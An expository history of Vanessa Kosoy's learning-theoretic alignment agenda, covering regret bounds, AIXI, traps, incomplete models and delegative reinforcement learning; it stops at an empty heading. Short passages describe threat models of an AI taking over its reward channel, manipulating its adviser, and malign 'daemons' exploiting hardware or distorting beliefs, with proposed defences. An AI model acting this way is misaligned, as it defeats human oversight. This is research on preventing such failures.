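# The learning-theoretic alignment agenda from 2018 to 2025

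## Concepts and people needed to follow the history

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. It aims to derive guarantees of alignment from a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Vanessa Kosoy published the first outline in 2018 and has led the work since. She has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and, as she told Will Petillo in a December 2023 interview, spent a long career in algorithm engineering, mostly computer vision, before she began working on AI risk in her free time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study existential risk from AI, later began to fund her research; MIRI (2016) describes her as a research associate. Alexander Appel has worked with her from early on. They wrote *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*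 (2016) and later the posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism, which is the part of the agenda that outsiders most often mistake for all of it.

Learning theory studies when a learner can succeed and how much data and computation it needs. In her 2023 restatement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues for using it to study alignment, partly because it allows proofs. If a model of an agent is precise enough, one can prove that a design is aligned within the model, and the remaining doubt concerns the model's assumptions. She compares this with computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. She also argues that without a theory, it is hard to know whether an experimental result carries over to a larger system or a different architecture. And an AI has to learn human values before it can act on them, so a theorem about how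 fast agents learn also helps show whether the AI could learn those values in a practical time. Kosoy acknowledged to Petillo that the plan is weakened by the lack of a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. She hopes that others will find one and that it will fit into her theory.

### Policies, environments and regret

The agenda's basic setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from past observations, and an environment is a rule for producing observations from past actions. The simplest environments with any memory are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. Each state has a reward, here a number between 0 and 1.

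Utility is the quantity the agent should maximise, usually a sum of rewards over time. To keep an endless sum finite, theorists apply a time discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, and multiply the reward of round $n$ by $\gamma^n$. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, writes the utility of a history $x$, with state $x_n$ in round $n$ and reward function $R$, as

$$U(x,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n R(x_n).$$

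The factor $1-\gamma$ normalises the result to lie between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, roughly the next ten rounds matter, and with a discount of 0.999, roughly the next thousand do, so letting $\gamma$ approach 1 lengthens the horizon.

Regret is the utility an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. For a policy $\pi$, with $\mathrm{EU}$ for expected utility,

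$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\pi}(\gamma) = \max_{\pi'}\mathrm{EU}^{\pi'}(\gamma) - \mathrm{EU}^{\pi}(\gamma).$$

An agent faces a dial with four settings, one of which gives a reward of 1 in every round while the others give 0. If the agent knows the right setting, its utility is 1. If it doesn't, it can try the settings in turn, and at worst it gets 0 for three rounds and 1 in every round after that. Its utility is then $\gamma^3$ and its regret $1-\gamma^3$. The regret is 0.271 with $\gamma = 0.9$, about 0.030 with $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 0.003 with $\gamma = 0.999$, because the three lost rounds matter less over a longer horizon. Learning theorists say that an agent learns an environment when its normalised regret goes to zero as the horizon grows. (Without the normalising factor, they say that regret is sublinear, meaning that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds.) A regret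 bound is a theorem that limits regret for every environment in some class.

Bayesian theory instead judges a policy by its expected utility averaged over a prior, which gives each candidate environment a probability before the agent has observed anything. A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher average. But a policy with a high average can still do very badly in one environment, so in her 2023 restatement Kosoy seeks guarantees that hold for each environment separately, which statisticians call frequentist. She argues that we live in one universe, and that a good average over imaginary ones does not explain why an agent should do well in ours. She also notes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. This hints at a guarantee broader than a lucky fit to one environment.

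### AIXI, the starting model

Kosoy takes as her first sketch of an ideal agent a construction called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it by combining Bayesian planning with a prior that favours short programs. Every computable environment $\nu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If one environment needs ten more bits than another, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI is the policy $\pi$ that maximises

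$$\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_{\nu}^{\pi},$$

where $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\nu$. As observations come in, Bayes' rule moves weight away from the environments that predicted them badly. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because the maximisation already counts the future value of what an action would reveal.

Each ingredient corresponds to part of the informal idea of intelligence. Bayesian updating represents building models from ignorance, the preference for short programs represents Occam's razor, and expected utility represents planning towards a goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the exact but limited sense in which the result is optimal: no agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

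AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter offers a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. Its computation time is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$, so a limit of 100 bits multiplies $t$ by about $10^{30}$.

A second difficulty lies in the prior, and unlimited computing power would not remove it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts an example by Jan Leike and Hutter, the "dogmatic prior", which puts a very high probability on environments that give zero reward forever once the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. An AIXI with this prior sticks to that policy, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the belief. The agent is Bayes-optimal for its prior but may do badly in the actual world forever.

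### Two buttons

Even an agent with a sensible prior can do badly. Suppose it faces a panel with two buttons, A and B, and nothing on the panel indicates which is better. From the first press on, one button gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other gives 0, and no later action changes this. Hutter calls his version of this example "HeavenHell".

There are two possible environments, one in which A is the good button and one in which B is. An agent that knew which one it was in would press the right button at once and get a utility of 1. For any policy, let $p$ be the probability that its first press is A and $q$ the probability that its first press is B. These probabilities are the same in both environments, because the agent sees the same things until its first press. They add up to at most 1, and to less if the policy might never press a button. The policy's expected utility is at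 most $p$ where A is good and at most $q$ where B is good, so its regret is at least $1-p$ in the first environment and at least $1-q$ in the second. These two bounds add up to at least 1, so the policy's regret is at least one half in at least one of the environments.

This argument does not depend on the discount $\gamma$. With the dial, a longer future made the reward lost while learning negligible. Here it makes no difference, because pressing the wrong button forfeits all future reward. Tossing a coin gives a regret of exactly one half in both environments, and no policy can guarantee less. A Bayesian agent that thinks A is good with probability 0.9 will press A. This choice is Bayes-optimal and has an average regret of 0.1, but the agent's regret is 1 if B is the good button.

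The bad button is a trap, an action that causes a long-term loss nothing can undo, so the agent cannot safely try it in order to learn. Kosoy's 2019 paper defines an action in an MDP as a trap in a given state if, in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to 1, the best value attainable after it is lower than the best value attainable after some other action in that state. A mistake that lowers reward for a thousand rounds and then allows a full recovery is not a trap, because its effect on the value vanishes in the limit.

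Kosoy observes that most regret bounds avoid the issue. Some theorists assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or judge the agent in each episode only from the state its earlier actions left it in. Under the latter approach, later episodes don't penalize the agent for damage it has already done, and algorithms with good bounds for broad classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter. That may be harmless in a simulator, but Kosoy gives surgery, rescue work and spacecraft control as examples where it is not.

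Hutter is more forgiving and suggests counting a wrong press as one wrong decision, however much reward the agent loses, because an agent shouldn't be blamed much for a choice it had no information to make. He also reports a theorem that if any policy can learn to act optimally in every environment in a class, a Bayesian agent over that class will too, so AIXI is not at fault in the two-button example. Kosoy's restatement also attributes the problem to the usual definition of the guarantee rather than to the agent. But a standard that counts an irreversible catastrophe as one mistake is of little use to people who fear a single irreversible mistake. The 2018 outline partly addressed this by letting the agent hand control to a human adviser who already knows which actions are safe.

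### A world larger than the agent

So far, the agent's hypotheses have always included the true environment. Learning theorists call this the realizable case, and nonrealizability means that the true environment is not among the hypotheses. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) calls the realizable case often unrealistic because it requires the environment to be simpler than the observer. A forecaster always takes more computation than any single hypothesis it considers. But a real agent is part of its world and shares it with other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. AIXI has the same problem. Its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so they don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

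Bayesian updating can then fail badly, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of binary digits that come in pairs. A machine too complex for the agent to simulate produces the first digit of each pair, which is 1 about 99 per cent of the time, and the second digit always copies the first. The agent starts with two equally probable hypotheses. Under the first, the first digit of each pair is a fair coin toss and the second copies it. Under the second, every digit is independently 1 with probability 0.99. After a hundred pairs, 99 of them 11 and one 00, Bayes' rule favours the second hypothesis by more than $10^{25}$ to one, because the first hypothesis, though right about the copying, gives 1 too low a probability as the first digit. Whenever a later pair begins with 0, the agent will expect a 1 to follow with 99 per cent confidence, and it will be wrong every time.

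Adding a third hypothesis that gets both features right would solve this toy case, but an agent smaller than its world cannot keep adding such hypotheses. Kosoy's 2017 paper instead uses incomplete models, which fix some features of the environment and leave the rest open. Mathematically, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. For example, "the second digit copies the first" becomes the set of all distributions in which that is true, with any distribution over the first digits. If such a set is also closed, it is called a credal set. For a single binary digit, a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of a 1 from 0.2 to 0.6.

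Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to any listed model that contains the true distribution. The theorem requires a technical condition on how the models behave as observations accumulate. The proof uses an imaginary betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts keep violating it, and the forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit. This limits how much any gambler can win, so the violations must die out. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses everything the model leaves open in response to the forecasts. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) restates the theorem for models made of computable intervals.

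The theorem covers forecasting but not how an agent should act. The 2018 outline proposed that an agent choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome under an incomplete model, and infra-Bayesianism later developed the idea with a more general kind of set, the infradistribution. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), Kosoy summarized infra-Bayesianism as a framework for the problem of nonrealizability in reinforcement learning.

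### Timeline, 2016 to 2025

- August 2016: Kosoy and Appel publish *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, on assigning probabilities to the answers of problems too costly to solve exactly.
- May 2017: Kosoy publishes the forecasting theorem for incomplete models.
- 2018: Kosoy publishes the outline of the learning-theoretic agenda.
- July 2019: Kosoy proves a regret bound for environments with traps, using an adviser.
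- 2020: Kosoy and Appel begin their sequence of posts on infra-Bayesianism.
- 2021: Kosoy introduces infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the physical universe and the computations it runs.
- 2023: Kosoy restates the agenda, partly to help researchers who compete for a prize that the nonprofit ALTER had already announced for work on it.
- 2024: Kosoy completes a master's thesis with regret bounds for an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits, a simple class of learning problems.
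- October 2024: Kosoy releases video lectures on the agenda, linked from her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*.
- February 2025: Kosoy asks who would join a mentorship programme for the agenda.
- 2025: Appel and Kosoy publish regret bounds for a broad class of decision problems with convex sets of distributions as hypotheses.
- October 2025: Kosoy posts recorded lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers, a series that Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint co-organised.

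## The 2018 research outline and its first theorems

Kosoy published the outline of the learning-theoretic agenda on 4 July 2018 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. The essay, which won a prize, describes what a mathematical theory of alignment should achieve. It contains no new theorems but builds on results Kosoy had proved in 2017: the forecasting theorem for incomplete models, and two regret bounds for agents that can ask a human adviser to act for them.

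### The case for rigour

Kosoy argues that people may get only one attempt at building a superintelligent AI, in which case nobody will have tested the design under the conditions that matter. She therefore wants researchers to prove their mathematical assumptions, or at least to support them as well as complexity theorists support their best-known conjectures. The eventual aim is a quantitative theory of risk that designers could use to estimate how likely a given AI is to be misaligned.

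She doesn't expect the whole solution to be rigorous. Some numbers in the risk estimate would have to come from studying evolution, human brains, physics and weaker AI systems, with cautious margins of error. Designers could also add unproven heuristics, as long as these only make the AI more capable and don't affect the assumptions of the safety proof. If such a heuristic failed, the AI would be less useful than its designers hoped, but still aligned.

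Alignment also involves questions that no experiment can settle, such as what it means for an imperfectly rational person to have values. Kosoy would judge answers to these roughly as scientists judge theories, by whether they are simple and fit intuition where intuition seems reliable. Researchers can then try the answers on new cases. She expects to start from grossly oversimplified models and try to remove their assumptions one at a time.

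The agenda assumes that intelligence has a mathematical theory. Kosoy conjectures that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories, and she considers intelligence a natural concept. She defines it as an agent's ability to promote its goals in an environment it doesn't fully know, an ability that does much to shape the physical universe. She wouldn't expect a tractable mathematical theory of Rococo architecture or a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She considers values natural too, because intelligence is always used in pursuit of something and because it is easy to imagine aliens with an alignment problem of their own. Human values can be natural without being perfectly well defined, just as the Sun's centre of mass is definite enough for astronomers even though it depends on which particles one counts as part of the Sun.

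The evidence for this conjecture is thin. Kosoy points to the record of natural science and computer science, but a concept can be important in nature and still have no compact theory. She was less sure of a related idea, that strong AI could run on a simple algorithm. In the comments she argued that if human intelligence were a bundle of unrelated tricks, selection on prehistoric problems probably wouldn't have produced minds that could land on the moon. A commenter suggested a middle position, that intelligence is a large collection of innovations that each help a little across many tasks, and compared it to the human body, which can manipulate many kinds of objects without any simple core. Kosoy answered that the body does have a core (a spine, jointed arms and legs, fingers) and that the rest is refinement. She added that only a few innovations would matter for coarse questions, such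 as whether computing time grows polynomially. That may be right, but a theory built on coarse questions could leave out much of what makes a real AI work.

### Desiderata before algorithms

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts two ways of working. He and many others start with an algorithm that might scale to human-level AI, such as a deep neural network or the learning algorithms of the brain, and ask how to make it safe. Kosoy starts with desiderata, precise criteria that would make any algorithm that meets them safe, and then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. In the outline, she uses specific algorithms mostly to show that a guarantee is achievable, and she is content to discard them afterwards. The guarantees are usually regret bounds, which limit how badly the AI can fail people if the utility in the bound is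 what they actually want.

Kosoy also orders the work in three stages. The first is information-theoretic analysis of how much an agent could learn from its observations if computation were free. The second, which she calls weak feasibility, lets computing time grow polynomially with the number of hypotheses. The third, strong feasibility, requires polynomial time even for the full hypothesis space. If it takes 30 bits to specify a hypothesis, there are about a billion hypotheses. A weakly feasible algorithm may examine every one of them, but a strongly feasible algorithm has to find a good one in time polynomial in the number of bits.

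Deep learning seems to cross this gap in practice, although training a neural network exactly is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Kosoy was already leaving this puzzle to others in 2018, and in the meantime she would accept designs that need a similar "miracle" to run fast enough. The risk of working in this order is that researchers may do most of the mathematics before learning that a guarantee has no practical algorithm.

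### Universal reinforcement learning

The outline has four parts, and three of them depend on the one Kosoy calls universal reinforcement learning. Its aim is to find a guarantee strong and general enough to define intelligence. AIXI has no such guarantee, because of traps and because it cannot model a world that contains agents as complex as itself. Kosoy calls this second problem irreflexivity.

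Kosoy lists two more complaints against AIXI. The first is that it assumes nothing in the environment can alter its algorithm, although someone who breaks into a robot's computer can do so. The second is that it seems to go wrong in puzzles like Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Kosoy suspects that neither complaint needs a separate theory. An agent can treat damage to its own code as a trap, although it can't learn about such damage by trial and error. If AIXI plays Newcomb's problem many times, it will learn that the closed box contains the money whenever it takes only that box.

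For irreflexivity, Kosoy went back to the incomplete models of her 2017 forecasting paper. There Kosoy had described them as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty, the latter being uncertainty to which one cannot attach probabilities. The forecaster in that paper only watches. An agent also acts, so in the outline an incomplete model becomes a set of environments. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all environments, an incomplete model $\Phi$ is a nonempty convex subset of $\mathcal{E}$, and the agent rates a policy $\pi$ by its guaranteed expected utility

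$$\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\bowtie\pi}[U],$$

where $\mu\bowtie\pi$ stands for the distribution of histories when $\pi$ interacts with $\mu$.

The paired digits illustrate this rule. Suppose the agent must guess each digit in advance and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Its only model is that the second digit of each pair copies the first. It can always guess the second digit correctly, but it should toss a coin for the first, because any predictable guess could be wrong every time. Over a long horizon this guarantees an average reward of three quarters per digit, and no policy can guarantee more. If the machine outputs a 1 as the first digit 99 per cent of the time, the agent misses nearly a quarter of the available reward, unless it also has a model that captures this regularity.

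An agent will have a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of incomplete models and won't know which of them are true. Kosoy calls $\mathcal{H}$ learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi^*_\gamma$, one for each time discount $\gamma$, such that for every $\Phi$ in $\mathcal{H}$

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big(\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu\bowtie\pi}[U_\gamma]-\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu\bowtie\pi^*_\gamma}[U_\gamma]\Big)=0.$$

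This adapts the earlier definition of learning to worst cases. The agent has to approach the best utility that anyone who knew $\Phi$ could guarantee, which may be much less than someone who knew the true environment could get. Bayesian planning also has a counterpart, in which one assigns probabilities to the incomplete models, picks an environment from each, and mixes these environments using the probabilities as weights. The set of all such mixtures is itself an incomplete model, and the policy with the highest worst-case utility over it learns $\mathcal{H}$ whenever $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable.

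Kosoy calls these sets crisp, because an environment is either in the set or outside it. The outline also proposes fuzzy models, in which a function $\phi$ gives each environment a degree of membership between 0 and 1, with at least one environment at 1. The value of a policy becomes

$$\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{E}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu\bowtie\pi}[U]+1-\phi(\mu)\big).$$

An environment with full membership counts as before. An environment with membership 0.7 gets a bonus of 0.3, so it determines the minimum only if the policy does especially badly there. An environment with membership 0 gets a bonus of 1 and has no effect, because utility lies between 0 and 1.

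Fuzzy models can also express a guarantee relative to an existing policy $\pi_0$. Let $\phi(\mu)$ be the expected utility of $\pi_0$ in environment $\mu$. The value of a new policy is then 1 plus its smallest advantage over $\pi_0$ across all environments, which is negative where the new policy does worse. Since $\pi_0$ itself scores exactly 1, an agent that learns this model learns to do at least as well as $\pi_0$ in every environment, even if it never learns how the environment behaves.

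Kosoy thought this could also justify assuming a finite MDP, as most regret bounds require. Physical reality is presumably not a finite MDP, but one can divide its states into finitely many cells and let an imaginary opponent choose the exact state within each cell. The outline proposes regret bounds for such games but doesn't prove any. Kosoy and Appel later used the idea of attaching constants to distributions in infra-Bayesianism.

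Kosoy also hoped to use the world's layered structure. Fast processes settle while slow ones barely change, physicists could study large objects before they knew about small ones, and a learner can identify the general kind of environment it is in before the details. Most known bounds guarantee good performance only after an agent has gone through many full cycles of action and recovery. Kosoy wanted bounds that don't depend on this trial and error, because she expects a superintelligence to succeed at some decisive tasks on the first attempt.

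### Ways to learn values

Even a perfect learner needs a source of information about what people want. The outline's section on value learning protocols considers several sources. Designers could write down a utility function, but human values are hard to specify. They could also send a reward signal by hand, though an AI that maximises the signal has a reason to take control of the channel that carries it. People could explain their values in ordinary language, whose meaning the AI would have to learn. The AI could in principle analyse a complete description of a human brain, which Kosoy considers useful mainly for thought experiments.

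An AI could also learn preferences by watching what people do, but people can only demonstrate preferences they are able to satisfy. Kosoy imagines being offered a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, in which she would gain $100 for winning and lose $100 for losing. If she declined, an AI that could beat Kasparov would not know whether she feared losing, disliked chess or didn't want money. She compares the difficulty to the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution, since a person can often recognise a good result that they could never have produced.

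Kosoy's answer is a protocol called learning by teaching. An adviser gives advice to an operator, who acts on the world, and the AI can stand in for either of them. Suppose the operator is trying to match up the nodes of two networks, which is too hard for people to do reliably. The AI may never discover what the operator is trying to do by watching failed attempts. But it can guess several possible tasks, offer a solution to each, and see which one the operator accepts. Bad advice could irreversibly manipulate the operator, so the AI has to learn from the adviser and operator which advice is safe. Kosoy had already proved theorems about a simpler protocol of this type.

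### Learning from an adviser

In each round of delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent can either act or delegate to an adviser, who picks from the same list of actions. The agent sees what the adviser did and what happened next. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes that the adviser never takes a trap action and that, in every state, it has a probability greater than some $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal or nearly so in the long run. Kosoy calls such an adviser $\epsilon$-sane. It may otherwise be quite incompetent, and in an environment without traps, even an adviser who acts at random is sane.

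The agent knows the possible states and the reward of each, but not how actions change the state. It starts with $N$ hypotheses. Each one describes both the environment and the adviser, so it assigns a probability to everything the adviser might do. Kosoy's 2019 version of the algorithm gives all hypotheses equal probability at first and divides time into intervals of $T$ rounds. The agent then proceeds as follows.

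1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis. This is posterior sampling, an established method of exploration.
2. In each round, it looks up the action that this policy recommends and checks it against every hypothesis it still holds. If under any of them the adviser would never take that action in the current state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
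3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule on the new state and, if it delegated, on the adviser's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If it has just discarded the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

Such an agent needs to be fairly confident that the human could take an action in the current state before taking it itself. It can therefore act in states where it has never watched the human, provided its hypotheses cover them. Kosoy stated this requirement when correcting Byrnes, who had at first described the agent as restricting itself to actions it had seen the human take.

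The check in step 2 protects the agent from traps. A sane adviser never enters one, so every trap fails the check as long as the agent still holds the true hypothesis. Step 4 brings back a small risk, because the agent might discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy accepts this risk because otherwise a very improbable hypothesis could force the agent to delegate forever.

Delegation also has to end, because the agent learns something each time it delegates. When the agent delegates over a proposed action, it assigns probability at least $\eta$ each to hypotheses under which the adviser takes that action with probability above $\epsilon$ and to hypotheses under which the adviser never takes it. Whatever the adviser then does helps the agent distinguish between them. Kosoy shows that the expected information gain from each delegation is at least of order $\eta\epsilon$. The agent's initial uncertainty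 is only $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

### The two buttons with an adviser

The agent at the two-button panel now has an adviser who never presses the wrong button, presses the right one with probability 0.1 in each round, and otherwise waits. Waiting forfeits only the current round's reward, so it isn't a trap, and the adviser is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1.

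The agent holds two hypotheses, each with probability one half. If it draws "A is good", it considers pressing A. But under "B is good" the adviser would never press A, so the agent delegates. It does the same if it draws "B is good". While the adviser waits, the agent learns nothing about the buttons, because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. When the adviser presses A, the probability of "B is good" drops to zero.

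On average this takes 10 delegated steps, or about 1 per cent of a horizon of 1,000 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the exact regret is

$$1-\frac{0.1}{1-0.9\gamma}\approx 0.009,$$

and it goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without the adviser, no policy could guarantee a regret below one half.

In this example the adviser does all the useful work, and the agent just doesn't interfere. The agent contributes more if the task repeats. Suppose each round gives reward only if someone presses the good button in that round, while a single press of the bad button still ends all reward permanently. Acting alone, the adviser collects a tenth of the possible reward, so its regret is 0.9. The agent watches until the adviser's first press and then presses the good button in every later round, so its regret is again about 0.009.

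### The regret bound

The 2017 post proves that for a finite set of hypotheses the agent's normalised regret is at most of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. If the horizon is about $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, the total loss grows like $n^{3/4}$. The rate is slow: to halve the bound on normalised regret, the horizon has to become 16 times longer. The 2019 paper makes the other quantities explicit. The agent's regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant $C$ times

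$$\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta}}+\Big(|\mathcal{A}|+\frac1\epsilon\Big)\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta^2}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much the agent can lose from a mistake that isn't fatal. The term $\eta N$ accounts for the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis. The term with $\bar t$ is the loss from ending each interval in a worse state than an optimal agent would have reached. The square root is the loss from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the last term is the loss from delegation. A higher threshold $\eta$ reduces delegation but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy lets $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate.

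For the worst hypothesis, this gives a regret of less than

$$C\left(N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac1\epsilon+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

With high probability, the agent delegates at most on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times, so the share of rounds in which it delegates goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The bound is much weaker at finite horizons than in the limit. The original two-button panel has $N=2$, three actions (counting waiting), $\epsilon$ about 0.1 and $\bar t=1$. Kosoy leaves $C$ unspecified. If it is 1, the bound at $\gamma=0.999$ is 1.04, which is uninformative because regret never exceeds 1. The bound falls below 0.1 only at horizons of more than 11 million rounds, although the actual regret is already below 0.01 at a horizon of 1,000. Some slack is normal in a theorem that covers every finite environment, but the dependence on $N$ is more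 serious. With 1,000 hypotheses and everything else unchanged, the bound stays above 1 until the horizon exceeds $10^{20}$ rounds. The agent also has to know its horizon in advance, because $\eta$ and $T$ depend on it.

The result in the 2017 post also covers MDPs that are not ergodic, meaning that some states cannot be reached from others. The two-button panel, for example, satisfies Kosoy's conditions even though the agent cannot return after pressing the bad button. A commenter, Michael Cohen, thought the result applied only to ergodic MDPs, which would exclude traps and make the theorem pointless. He based this on a line in a proof where Kosoy discards the states that the agent cannot reach from its starting point, but this step doesn't require the agent to be able to return.

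### When only the adviser knows the reward

DRL leaves out half of the alignment problem, because the agent sees the reward directly. Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a setting where only the adviser knows what is good, and the agent must infer it from the adviser's choices. The post allows any kind of environment, not only MDPs, but it requires a much better adviser. The adviser's most probable action must always be the optimal one, and the probability of other actions must fall steeply with the value they lose.

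A "soft maximiser", which usually picks the best action but sometimes a worse one, can meet the condition. A parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply it prefers better actions, and for a horizon of $n$ rounds, $\beta$ has to grow faster than $n^{2/3}$. According to a summary in the comments, the agent delegates in up to about $n^{2/3}$ rounds and loses about $1/\beta$ of the total value each time because the adviser is imperfect, so the combined loss vanishes only if $\beta$ outgrows $n^{2/3}$. In reply to a reader, Kosoy agreed that a soft maximiser might itself walk into a trap. The growth condition makes this danger vanish in the limit, but it also means that people would have to become more reliable the further ahead the AI plans.

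The bound for this inverse setting corresponds to a total loss of order $n^{2/3}$, better than the $n^{3/4}$ for DRL, but the theorem requires a more reliable adviser. An adviser who must also convey the reward has to be nearly always right, while a sane one is enough when the agent sees the reward.

Both versions seem to require that the adviser know where the traps are in the real world, which nobody does. Kosoy's partial answer is that the adviser can have only beliefs about the environment. If the agent assumes those beliefs are well calibrated, it approaches the best policy by those beliefs. It may still fall into a trap, but only if a well-informed adviser would have made the same mistake. From the adviser's point of view, building such an agent is a good decision. Kosoy argues that nothing better is possible when there is no warning of a trap in the environment.

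### Corruption and catastrophes

An adviser can also stop being trustworthy, for example because someone manipulates or replaces them, or because the AI takes over its own reward channel. The 2017 DRL post calls states where this has happened corrupt. Kosoy assumes that an uncorrupted adviser never moves into a corrupt state, and that some very good action always avoids corruption with certainty. Under these assumptions, the same regret bound holds. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced that Kosoy would present DRL at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. It notes that she left this result out of the DRL paper for lack of space, and that the protection from traps also covers harmful self-modification.

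Kosoy acknowledged that she had assumed a lot about the adviser. If the adviser already avoids every catastrophe, the AI has none to prevent, and she wrote in the post that she ultimately cared about catastrophe mitigation. In November 2017 she therefore proved a bound for a setting where some states are dangerous and carry a small risk of disaster in every round, for example because someone else might build an unaligned AI. The adviser has to be sane in safe states but may be slow or careless in dangerous ones.

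Her example resembles a combination lock. Reaching safety requires the right string of $n$ binary digits, and each round carries a small chance of disaster. The adviser enters and deletes digits at random and has some chance of confirming the right string when they reach it. Alone, they would take time on the order of $2^n$ and almost certainly fail. The agent has a fixed list of candidate strings. It enters one, delegates, and sees whether the adviser confirms it. If the risk per round and the discount rate shrink in proportion to fixed powers of $n$, the agent's probability of disaster falls to zero as $n$ grows, though only at the rate $n^{-1/4}$. An AI can thus save people from something they couldn't have escaped alone, if they can recognise a solution and the AI starts with a short enough list of possibilities.

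### Daemons and self-improvement

The outline's part on "taming daemons" concerns malign agents that an AI simulates while reasoning. Kosoy distinguishes Cartesian daemons, which do harm through the AI's proper outputs by distorting its beliefs, from non-Cartesian daemons, which exploit the hardware or break the software from inside.

Kosoy's main example of a Cartesian daemon comes from Paul Christiano. A superintelligence she calls Mu, somewhere in a vast multiverse, simulates many copies of an AI's situation on Earth. The AI reasons that it may well be in one of these simulations. Mu makes the simulations depart from Earth's history at a crucial moment and reward an action that would be disastrous on Earth. If the AI thinks it is more likely to be in a simulation than on Earth, it takes that action.

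A DRL agent would be unsure whether it was on Earth or in Mu's simulation, and at the crucial moment the two hypotheses would disagree about what the adviser might do, so the agent would delegate. The adviser would behave as people on Earth do, and the agent would drop the Mu hypothesis. In 2018 Kosoy had argued for this defence but had not proved it, and she concedes that it might fail if Mu could make its own hypothesis overwhelmingly more probable than the true one. This could happen in the 2019 algorithm, where the agent discards the Earth hypothesis once its probability falls below the threshold $\eta$ and then has no reason to delegate. Kosoy suggested a prior that counts the AI's own source code as a single unit of complexity, which would make the AI's location on Earth simpler to specify. Her post on the inverse setting had left the damage an adversary could do through the prior for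 future work.

She proposed to defend against non-Cartesian daemons by running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A daemon inside couldn't use physical side effects of the computation, because they would look like noise without the key. Encryption would slow the AI down a great deal, perhaps enough for an unaligned competitor to overtake it. Her alternative was to model the AI's hardware, software and immediate surroundings, and to verify formally that nothing can break the model from within and that very little information leaks out. She had no theory yet of how an aligned AI would defeat a daemon that could use the remaining leak.

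Recursive self-improvement, the last part of the outline, was a low priority. Kosoy found little rigorous support for the idea that an AI could improve itself explosively. She suggested treating a bad self-modification as a trap. The AI would explain each proposed modification to its adviser in plain language, using only explanations the adviser could have written, to avoid manipulation. She thought self-improvement might amount to an algorithm learning to use its own hardware well, which could go quickly for a while, but only up to a limit.

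### Jessica Taylor's objections

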